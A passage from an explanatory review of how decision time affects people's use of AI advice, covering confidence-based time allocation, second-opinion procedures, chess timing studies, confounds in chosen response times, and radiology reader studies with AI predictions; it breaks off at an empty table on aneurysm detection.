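The researchers suggest that the schedule itself made people distrust the AI. Under the rule, people spent most of their time on the AI's least reliable predictions, which may have made it seem worse than it was. Haste is a less likely explanation. The random-time group had 10 seconds on about half of its cases, so if haste had caused the drop, that group should have shown about half of it, but it agreed with the AI almost exactly as often as the equal-time group.

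This distrust would lower accuracy because the AI was right on 70% of the high-confidence cases. If the extra disagreements were spread in proportion across right and wrong advice, people rejected 2.8 more correct predictions and 1.2 more wrong ones per hundred such cases. Telling people the reason for the schedule reduced the problem.

### Slowing down some people and not others

Some people may need the extra time more than others. Swaroop and colleagues explored this with the participants who solved alien puzzles under time pressure and received a random mix of no advice, advice first and answer first. Half of the puzzles were easy and half were hard. The hard ones looked much the same but required more steps of reasoning. The AI was equally accurate on both kinds, so the hard puzzles were harder only for the person.

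The researchers split these participants in half by how often they copied bad advice. On hard puzzles, the half that copied more scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way but took longer when they answered first. The whole mixed group averaged 66 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 43 seconds when they saw the advice first.

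This suggests reserving the slower procedure for people who tend to overrely, and only on puzzles they find hard. But Swaroop and colleagues split the participants after the experiment, and the groups were small, probably about 23 people each, who would have seen about four hard puzzles in each format. The split may also exaggerate the benefit, because people who happened to copy a lot of bad advice on the advice-first puzzles were more likely to be in the half that copied more.

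The 55% score is also hard to explain by overreliance alone. Someone who copied the AI on every hard puzzle would have scored about 70%. Unless the AI did unusually badly on these puzzles, people who scored 55% must have rejected some good advice as well as accepting bad advice. Answering first may have helped people recognise correct advice.

*Adjust for Trust* used people's trust in the AI to decide when to slow them down. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's advice, revised their answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust from 0 to 10. In one experiment, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

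The researchers tested a pause on lay people answering science questions, with about 30 people in each group. Whenever someone's trust was above 8, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance or improve accuracy. The experiment had no group that paused on every question, so it cannot show that timing the pause according to trust mattered. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after each decision, because the researchers could not predict it well from behaviour alone.

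### Spending time where it can change the decision

A case can be uncertain without being worth extra time. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) compared ways of choosing which chest X-rays a radiologist should review. The study used an existing AI classifier and five radiologists' recorded readings of 500 images. It combined the radiologist's reading with the AI's estimate for the images chosen for review, and kept the AI's decision for the rest.

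When all errors counted equally, having a radiologist review the 10% of images on which the AI classifier was least certain raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for a random 10%. Choosing the images on which the radiologist's reading was most likely to improve the decision raised it by 8.8 points. The gains were large because the classifier was weak. Even when images were chosen at random, review corrected about 39 more errors than it introduced for every 100 images reviewed.

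The AI's uncertainty was less useful for choosing which images to review when one kind of error was worse than the other. If missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should act whenever the chance of disease is above one in six, so the closest decisions are those where the AI's estimate is near 17%. Reviewing the images with estimates nearest 50%, where the AI is least certain, achieved only about four-fifths of the gain from reviewing those nearest 17%. When false alarms were five times as bad as missed disease, reviewing the least certain images gained nothing, because the radiologists' readings could hardly ever change the decision.

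*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people checking answers from language models. It ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix them, how much harm they could do and how much the review costs. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, ranking by risk alone reduced people's exposure to wrong answers almost as much as the full ranking did. The full ranking did better on another measure, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

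The savings from careful allocation can also be much smaller with real data than in simulations. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that learns which tasks most need human checking and allocates more to them. In synthetic experiments, it matched the precision of an equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human judgments. In a survey with 68 tasks and over 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%.

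Extra scrutiny also affects the people whose cases receive it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers loan applications and criminal sentencing under British law. An AI is often less certain about people from groups under-represented in its training data, so a rule that flags low-confidence predictions would flag their cases more often. If a system passes uncertain cases to a human without showing the AI's prediction, these applicants may wait longer. If it shows the prediction with a warning, a loan officer might overrule an uncertain prediction in the applicant's favour. The analysis uses hypothetical cases, but it cites evidence that most overrides by lenders either are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off.

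### When the AI is confident and wrong

A rule based on confidence gives people the least time to catch errors that the AI makes confidently. The earlier example of 100 cases can show how much this matters, assuming that the AI is wrong on 8 of the 20 low-confidence cases and that extra time does not change how people treat correct advice. The example uses invented rates for how often people catch the AI's errors: 20% in 10 seconds, 30% in 17.5 seconds and 60% in 47.5 seconds.

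| AI's accuracy on the 80 high-confidence cases | Its errors on those cases | Errors caught, equal time | Errors caught, rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 85% | 12 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 70% | 24 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 60% | 32 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

The rule still catches more errors than equal time when the AI is moderately overconfident. It loses this advantage when the AI is right on only 70% of high-confidence cases, the rate in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. Showing people the confidence level could eliminate the advantage even with a more accurate AI. If people who saw the word "high" caught only 10% of confident errors, the rule would do no better than equal time with an AI that is right on 85% of high-confidence cases.

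The example assumes that people can catch a confident error as easily as any other if they have the same time. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people without AI were right on 61.8% of the cases that the AI got wrong with low confidence, but on only 29.8% of those it got wrong with high confidence. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the facts in the high-confidence cases seem to have misled people too. More time on those cases might not have helped, or might have made people less accurate. The rule does the most harm when the person could have seen the problem, for example because the patient's notes contain a fact that the AI never received.

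People can learn to discount an overconfident AI if they find out when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* included an AI that overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after every question and reported low trust more often with this AI than with one whose confidence was accurate. Radiologists may wait months for such feedback or never receive it.

### Asking a second person instead

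The team could also use its extra time to have a second person judge some cases. Berger and colleagues studied one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice. A case gets this extra human time whenever the first person and the AI disagree, however confident the AI is.

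Suppose that each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. Then

accuracy = p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person sides with the AI. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either alone.

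In this example, the second person has to settle 38% of cases. If the team had 1,750 seconds for 100 cases, it would have to make 138 judgments in that time, which leaves 12.7 seconds for each instead of 17.5. The formula does not account for any accuracy lost by deciding faster.

If the AI is accurate enough, the procedure does worse than the AI alone. Rearranging the formula shows that the procedure does better only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. For people who are right 70% of the time, this means the AI must be right less than about 84% of the time.

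Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure on their ten datasets by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate on average than giving one person AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although the uncertainty range included zero in four of them. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. When the AI also explained its advice, the procedure was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all from a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time without help.

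The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of these, about twice as often as people who saw its advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice rejected it 80% of the time.

Compared with AI advice, the procedure raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. A delay that makes people more sceptical lowers accuracy when the AI is right and raises it when the AI is wrong. If the rates carried over to Rastogi and colleagues' low-confidence cases, where the AI was right half the time, using a second person would lead to slightly lower accuracy than AI advice.

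The procedure also gives no extra time to cases where the first person and the AI make the same error. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people's errors correlate strongly both with one another and with the AI's, the procedure cannot be more accurate than both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. In six real datasets, it was up to 10 points more accurate than the majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

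Part of the advantage over AI advice may come from using more human time, since the procedure required 1.20 to 1.49 people per case and AI advice required one. Berger and colleagues did not test how people with AI advice would have done with 20% to 49% more time, so their results do not show whether a second opinion helps more than giving the first person longer to decide.

The procedure's advantage also depends heavily on who the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into three groups by unaided accuracy. When the first person came from the least accurate group, the procedure did 17 points better than AI advice if the second person came from the most accurate group, but one point worse if the second person also came from the least accurate. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every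 case and ask its senior specialists to settle only the disagreements.

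## Whether slower decisions are more often right

Most studies of AI advice record how long people choose to take, so researchers can easily check whether slower answers were more often right. But how long people take depends on the case and the person, so a difference in accuracy between slow and fast answers can reflect those factors as well as any benefit of thinking longer.

Difficult cases make people both slower and less accurate. Skill often makes them faster and more accurate. Motivated people tend to take longer and make fewer mistakes, but they may also have read the instructions more carefully. Distracted people take longer without thinking more about the case, as when a doctor answers the phone halfway through reading a scan. Deliberating for longer may also improve the answer.

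These influences can produce opposite correlations in the same data. In the invented example below, two people read the same 100 cases, half easy and half difficult.

| Reader | Easy cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 92% right in 10 s | 62% right in 20 s | 77% right in 15 s |
| Careful | 96% right in 20 s | 74% right in 40 s | 85% right in 30 s |
| Average of both | 94% right in 15 s | 68% right in 30 s | 81% right in 22.5 s |

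The careful reader takes twice as long as the hasty reader and is right more often. But both readers spend longer on difficult cases and still make more mistakes on them, so each reader's slow answers are less accurate than their quick ones. If a researcher pooled all 200 answers, accuracy would fall from 92% for 10-second answers to 79% for 20-second answers and 74% for 40-second answers. None of these comparisons shows whether the hasty reader would improve by slowing down, since the careful reader may be better trained.

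### Professional chess players without advice

Tournament chess provides unusually good data on how long people choose to think, because clocks time every move and a computer can judge its quality. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games between professionals. They used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move in each position, but the players had no advice from it. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory.

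Chess players were more likely to play the best move when they moved faster. In classical games, where each player has at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point drop in the chance of playing the best one. In blitz games, where players typically have three minutes plus two seconds per move, ten extra seconds were associated with a drop of about 11 percentage points. Both results come from comparing moves by the same player in the same game, so differences in skill between players cannot explain them.

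Sunde and colleagues then adjusted for the time left on the clock, the number of positions the program had to search, and the gap in quality between the best move and the second best. The figures shrank only to 1.8 points per minute in classical games and about 9 points per ten seconds in blitz. Accuracy fell steadily from the quickest tenth of moves to the slowest, and leaving out positions that followed a capture or a check did not change the result, so a few obvious moves do not explain the pattern.

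The researchers explain this by suggesting that players spend longer on positions they personally find difficult, which fits the optimal-stopping theory described earlier. They looked for signs of this using Maia, a program trained to predict human moves rather than find the best ones. Players did better when the move Maia predicted was close to the best move, which suggests that these positions were easier for people. But adjusting for the Maia measures barely changed the link between time and quality. Either much of the difficulty players experience is specific to the player and the moment, or Maia measures it poorly. The version they used imitates players rated 1,900, far below the professionals in the study, who were rated 2,500 or more.

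With the time spent on the move held constant, chess players with more time left on the clock chose better moves, so the result does not mean that players should hurry. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compares imposed and chosen time more directly, in even stronger players. It examined 20 grandmasters who played both a standard and a blitz tournament in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, in 1998 or 1999. The standard games allowed an average of three minutes per move and the blitz games 7.5 seconds. The researchers matched 104 pairs of games so that each player faced the same opponents in both.

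The average loss per move, measured in pawns against a computer's choice, nearly doubled in blitz, from 0.20 to 0.38, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. Mistakes were more common (27% of moves, compared with 20%) and larger. A drop this large suggests that even the best players need time to think, though they may also have cared less about the blitz tournament, which was an addition to the main event.

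Vidulich and Tsang also studied how long players chose to spend on their moves, in 11 world championship chess matches between seven players. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received more time. From move 21 to move 40, players sped up and their mistakes became more serious. Just after move 40, with more time available, they slowed down and played better.

Within most of these stages, however, slow moves were worse than fast ones, because players moved quickly when the position was clear. In the last five moves before the deadline, fast moves were worse, because players had to hurry whether the position was clear or not. Slow moves also included more mistakes than fast moves, but smaller ones. Long thought may have prevented some serious blunders in difficult positions, which a simple count of mistakes would not show.

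### Slower people and slower cases

In the chess data, slow moves are worse when researchers compare moves by the same player. When they compare different people, the slower ones can be more accurate. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 126 online participants to work out which of six ships was hostile. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's ship or copied its movements. Participants moved their ship between 5 and 35 times, watched how the others responded, and answered when they were ready.

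Participants who took more steps were more accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.47. The number of steps accounted for about 22% of the variation in accuracy between people. Case difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the software generated each trial at random and everyone completed 26 of them. Motivation is more plausible, since attentive participants would collect more evidence and use it better.

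Extra moves probably also helped directly, because each one gave new information about the ships. On 16 of the trials, an automated aid highlighted the most suspicious ship from the sixth move onwards. The aid also became more reliable as evidence accumulated, and in simulations its accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves. Participants who kept going therefore got better advice as well as more evidence. The correlation was 0.37 with the aid and 0.33 without it.

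The aid made people faster and more accurate. They took an average of 15.9 steps with it and 20.0 without it, and their accuracy rose by roughly 25 points to 75%. A reader could therefore conclude that quick decisions are better by comparing trials with and without the aid, or that slow ones are better by comparing participants. Patton and colleagues did not report the correlation between steps and accuracy within each person's trials. It could well be negative, because about a quarter of ship movements were random and people would take more steps when these made the pattern unclear.

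Opposite signs also appear in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021). In this study, 18 medical students and graduates labelled terms in clinical notes. They had to find the right concept for each term among more than 400,000. For example, they had to decide whether "MS" meant multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. Some participants saw a list of ten suggestions and could search for other labels if none fitted.

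When the list contained a correct label, participants took a median of 2 seconds to choose one. When it did not, they took 10 seconds and correctly labelled only about half of the terms. These terms were difficult for both people and the software. Participants without any suggestions also took 10 seconds on them and labelled 52% correctly, compared with 49% for those with the standard list, so the bad suggestions were probably not the main cause of the delay or the errors.

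To separate the effect of advice from the difficulty of the terms, Levy and colleagues removed the correct label from some of the lists shown to one group. That group was right on these terms 53% of the time, compared with 76% for the other participants. The group searched on 73% of these terms, compared with 82% of the terms that the software usually got wrong. They seem to have expected the software to list the correct label and to have looked less carefully when it was missing. Missing advice therefore caused errors on these terms, although it had seemed harmless on the difficult ones.

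In a second stage, the software filled in labels before participants started. When a suggested label was wrong, participants took about 5 seconds longer than people starting from scratch, but the typical participant still accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Slower cases again had more errors, but participants who worked faster overall tended to make more mistakes. Some accepted suggestions in under a second, while one of the most careful took almost twice as long as the median. This difference appears to reflect care more than ability, because participants' accuracy in the first stage did not predict how many wrong labels they accepted. With only 18 people, a few individuals could have produced the pattern.

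Some studies pool judgments by different people on different cases in a single comparison. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people, without AI advice, whether news texts were real or fake and whether a person or a machine had written them. Judgments that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were correct 74.1% of the time on whether the text was real or fake, compared with 67.3% for faster judgments. On whether a person or a machine wrote it, the figures were 56.4% and 47.8%.

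The researchers suggest that making readers pause briefly might help them, but caution that their comparison does not prove it. Participants made an average of only about five judgments each, so the slow and fast halves must contain many different people. Fatigue could also contribute to the difference in accuracy. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% on a participant's first ten texts to 60.9% on texts 21 to 30. If people also sped up as they tired, fast judgments would be less accurate even if speed itself did no harm.

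### Time spent disagreeing with advice

Advice affects decision time partly through whether people agree with it. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) had 199 people hear advice from a computer-animated face and then judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. People answered faster and felt more confident when they agreed with the advice. The advisers looked human, but AI advice could easily have the same effect. If so, quick answers would mostly be those on which the person and the AI agree. Many of these would be right, but they would also include mistakes that both make.

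Disagreements with the AI show more clearly how time relates to the use of advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in 40 images of virtual creatures. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms. Participants judged all the images alone, then again in a different order with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

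Johnson randomly assigned 24 people to a low-stakes group and 28 to a raised-stakes group. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that they would lose part of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. In the end, everyone received the full £4.50.

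With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took longer, followed wrong advice more often, and was no more accurate. This shows the effect of raising the stakes but not of the extra time, because worry about the consequences could have made people both slower and more willing to defer to the AI. The two groups also rated the task as about equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different.

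Johnson then looked only at images on which a participant's original answer differed from the AI's. The table gives odds ratios for decisions that took one standard deviation longer. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely when people took longer. The raised-stakes ratios are the low-stakes ratios multiplied by Johnson's estimates of how raised stakes changed them (1.45 for right advice and 0.32 for wrong advice).

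| Outcome | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to right advice | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Keeping a right answer against wrong advice | 3.09 | 0.99 |

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong, so taking longer went with better decisions only when the AI was wrong. The typical participant there switched to right advice 61% of the time and resisted wrong advice 42% of the time. Starting from these figures, the odds ratios imply that people who took one standard deviation longer would switch to right advice about 48% of the time and resist wrong advice about 69% of the time.

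Longer decisions went with better resistance to wrong advice under low stakes, but not under raised stakes, where the odds ratio was about 1 (3.09 × 0.32). Johnson's abstract makes the stronger claim that participants under raised stakes deferred more to incorrect advice as they took longer, which would require an odds ratio clearly below 1.

The low-stakes estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 1.03 to 7. The AI was wrong on only 12 images, so the estimate is based on at most 288 decisions by the 24 people in that group. Some participants may also have changed their answers because they were unsure of them, rather than because of the AI.

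*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), where DGP means "data-generating process", reports the opposite relation between time and following advice. Participants stated a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their belief with a slider. Those who took longer after seeing the advice moved further towards it. The time they had spent on their original belief did not predict how far they moved.

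Part of this difference could come from the starting point, as with the timed experiments of Rastogi and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues. Johnson's participants made their second judgment with the AI's answer in front of them, while the slider participants started from a belief they had just stated. A simpler explanation for the slider result is that the change of mind may have caused the longer decision, rather than the other way round, because it takes time to decide how far to move the slider and then move it.

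### When people try harder

Paying people more for correct answers might make them slower and more accurate, if motivation has those effects. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 302 online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In an answer-first design, each person judged eight reviews under each of three conditions, in random order. The AI was right on half of the reviews.

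In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents. Under payment pressure, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. People then took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy was largely unchanged. Without explanations from the AI, it rose slightly. With written explanations from a language model, it fell slightly. (Haduong and Smith also give an average of about 30 seconds per review for both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with such a large increase.)

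The extra effort may not have helped because people could see little relevant difference between genuine and fake reviews. In earlier research, people spotted fake reviews in this collection only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. This is close to the hopeless case in the drift-diffusion model, where more time does not improve accuracy. By contrast, payment and feedback did help people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where they could solve the problems by thinking.

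In the third condition, participants earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Accuracy fell slightly. People who saw explanations also accepted right advice less often and wrong advice more often. Yet they used only 20 of the 30 seconds on average, and Haduong and Smith conclude that they were anxious and rushed. The drop in accuracy may therefore reflect the stress of a countdown as well as having less time.

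### Human time and the length of AI reasoning

If difficulty is the main reason for slow decisions, cases that take people a long time might also require more work from an AI. Researchers can test this with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by measuring the length of that text. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared these lengths with human response times on seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and logic. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to Davidson's summary in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026).

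Davidson looked for the same relation in a task without correct answers. 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Some pairs were easy because only one post contained a serious slur. When both posts contained the same slur, people had to consider other details and took about 31% longer. Six reasoning models wrote between 51% and 306% more on these pairs. Because Davidson deliberately varied the difficulty, this is good evidence that difficulty lengthens both human decisions and AI reasoning.

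For single decisions, the time people took was only weakly correlated with the length of AI reasoning, at 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations rose to 0.85 to 0.93. Averaging removes much of the variation between readers and from momentary distraction. So one slow decision is weak evidence that a case is difficult, but if many people are slow on a type of case, it probably is difficult.

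Long problems take people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more, so length can create a misleading correlation between people's time and the model's output. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between problem length and the time people took. Length alone could therefore account for nearly half of the variation in time between problems, and the researchers removed its effect before comparing people with models. Davidson's posts were all similar in length.

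Researchers disagree about what the parallel means. A model may write more on difficult problems because it learned from examples in which difficult problems had long solutions. The text may also poorly reflect the computation that produces the answer, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the text's length a coarse measure of the model's effort. But reasoning length can indicate difficulty even if models and people solve the problem in completely different ways.

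This could help a hospital decide which cases should get more time, because an AI can process a case before any doctor sees it. Reasoning length would then be used as AI confidence was in the experiments on allocating time. But a case that takes both people and AI a long time may be difficult for both, so extra time may help little. Davidson's results also cover how long people take but not how often they are wrong, because the moderation task had no correct answers.

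### Comparing like with like

A better way to analyze chosen time is to measure how slow a decision was for that person and that case. Suppose the average decision in a clinic takes 20 seconds, one doctor averages 25 seconds, and doctors average 30 seconds on one scan. Researchers would expect this doctor to spend about 35 seconds on that scan, which is the 20-second average plus 5 for the doctor and 10 for the scan. If the reading took 50 seconds, 15 seconds are unexplained. Researchers can then test whether readings with more unexplained time are more often right.

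Testing whether slower decisions are more often right requires several people to judge the same cases, and each person to judge many of them. Sunde and colleagues could compare a player's moves within a game, but chess positions rarely repeat after the opening, so they had to rely on computer measures of difficulty. Johnson's participants all judged the same 40 images, and the statistical model included a separate baseline accuracy for each person and each image. These baselines do not fully separate slow decisions from slow people. If Johnson measured time on one scale for everyone, the odds ratios partly compare slow participants with quick ones.

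Analysts also need to separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. In Johnson's low-stakes group, the odds ratios imply that when participants took longer, they were 13 percentage points less likely to switch to right advice and 27 points more likely to resist wrong advice. If the AI was right in about two-thirds of disagreements, these differences would cancel out, and an analyst who pooled all the disagreements would find no relation between time and accuracy, even though time was strongly related to both switching and resistance.

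Even this analysis cannot control for difficulty specific to one person and one case. A radiologist who has never seen a rare tumour may take a long time over it and get it wrong, while colleagues recognise it at once. Neither the radiologist's average speed nor the average time for that scan would account for the delay. Sunde and colleagues suspect that this kind of difficulty explains the slow, weak moves in their data.

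Researchers can hold skill and difficulty constant by recording a person's answer to the same case more than once. Vidulich and Tsang describe an experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave chess players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. The players' final moves were better on average than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. However, the first move a player mentioned may not be the one they would have made in a hurry.

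An answer-first design allows a similar comparison of answers before and after AI advice, but any change could come from the advice or from the extra time. A control group that reconsiders for equally long without advice would separate the two effects. In an advice-first design, asking for an early answer could itself change the final decision, because people may stick to what they first said. Researchers could avoid this by stopping people at random times and asking for only one answer per case, but then the researchers would set the decision time instead of the participants.

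## Medical specialists reading cases with and without AI

Radiology researchers routinely run reader studies, in which radiologists read the same past cases with and without AI, usually a few weeks apart so that they forget the images. The researchers check each reading's accuracy against the known correct diagnosis and record how long each reading took.

In a reader study, the researchers decide when the AI is available, but the radiologists decide how long to spend on each case. The study can therefore measure the effect of AI on both time and accuracy, but not the effect of time on accuracy. Radiologists who become both faster and more accurate with AI may still have lost some accuracy by speeding up. The invented example below uses the drift-diffusion model to show how, assuming that AI doubles the strength of the evidence a radiologist takes in.

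| Reading | Drift | Threshold | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| With AI, equally careful | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| With AI, less careful | 1 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.42 |
| With AI, more careful | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

If the radiologist became less careful, a reader study would show accuracy rising by seven points and reading time halving, but it would not show the eight points of accuracy lost through reduced care. AI has eased the tradeoff between speed and accuracy because the radiologist can now be more accurate in the same time, but slowing down would still make them more accurate.

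### Chest X-rays and 227 radiologists

Most reader studies involve a few radiologists from one hospital. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals, estimated the probability of various conditions, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

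The researchers separately varied two kinds of help: the AI's estimated probability of each condition, and the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI never saw the clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the probability estimates of five experienced chest radiologists and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%.

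By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates gave a score of 0.88. But when the researchers used the consensus of the other participants as the standard instead of the five experts, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

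Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average error, the distance between their stated probability and the correct answer of 0 or 1, stayed at about 0.23. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the error by 4%.

AI added 5.9 seconds, or about 4%, to the radiologists' average reading time of 154.3 seconds, and clinical history added 8.1 seconds. Although the delays were similar, only the history improved their accuracy, so the extra time alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The history contained facts that were not in the X-ray, while the AI had analysed the same image the radiologists were reading.

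The average effect of AI combined gains on some cases with losses on others. Radiologists did better with AI when its predicted probability of a condition was below 20%, a confident prediction that the condition was absent. They did worse with AI when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range. These cases were difficult for the AI, and radiologists working alone were more accurate on them than the AI was.

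Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI helped radiologists who had been uncertain without it but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Some of this pattern could arise without any AI, because a person who gives an unusually confident answer once tends to give a less confident one the next time. The differences by the AI's confidence do not have this problem, because the AI's prediction for each X-ray stayed the same.

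### Counting the same shadow twice

To explain the losses, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own reading:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The equation has the same form as Rastogi and colleagues' anchoring formula after taking logarithms, and both weights should again be 1. The AI's evidence should include only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading.

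The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists' own reading, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of anchoring. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. This second error could explain why the advice did harm. Underweighting alone would not, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction.

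Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and the same shadow leads both the radiologist and a well-calibrated AI to estimate a 30% chance of it. If the AI's estimate is based on nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30%. But 30% is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent takes it as a second sign of disease. With the fitted weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 37%.

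Looking at the X-ray for longer would probably not correct this mistake, because the image does not show how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the radiologist's own. The average also hides differences between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with AI.

### When to leave the radiologist out

If assistance often fails to help, a hospital could give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this. For each possible AI prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, and chose the option with the lowest total cost:

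total cost = m × (expected loss from errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

Here m is the cost in dollars of a missed diagnosis. The researchers inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm counts about half as much. A reading by a radiologist costs $10, roughly what the researchers paid, and the AI is free. A reading with AI also costs $10, because AI did not meaningfully change how long radiologists took.

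For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Radiologists should be involved in more cases as that cost rises, but in only 51% even when it is very high, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors would save $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, and would also reduce the loss from errors.

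The delegation policy goes further than the rule Rastogi and colleagues tested, which gave people 10 seconds on the cases where the AI was confident. Under this policy, radiologists spend no time on about half the cases and their usual time, nearly three minutes, on the others. The calculation does not show whether they would do even better by spending the saved time on the remaining cases.

The policy applies to one condition at a time, although an X-ray can show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew they were receiving only the cases the AI found uncertain. They might slow down or recommend follow-up more often.

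Agarwal and colleagues first released their study in 2023, using an academic AI model from 2019. A newer AI could change the division of work, since a more accurate one should decide more cases alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's advice with the other evidence, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000.

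### Two aneurysm studies with opposite effects on time

In the chest X-ray experiment, AI barely changed reading time. Two studies found larger effects, in opposite directions, when radiologists searched brain scans for aneurysms (artery bulges that can burst). *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists in Munich on 20 scans. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) tested two in Lausanne on 100 scans.

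The table gives sensitivity, the share of aneurysms that readers found, and specificity, roughly the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared. Times are averages for Munich and medians for Lausanne.

| Readers | Seconds, without and with AI | Sensitivity, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
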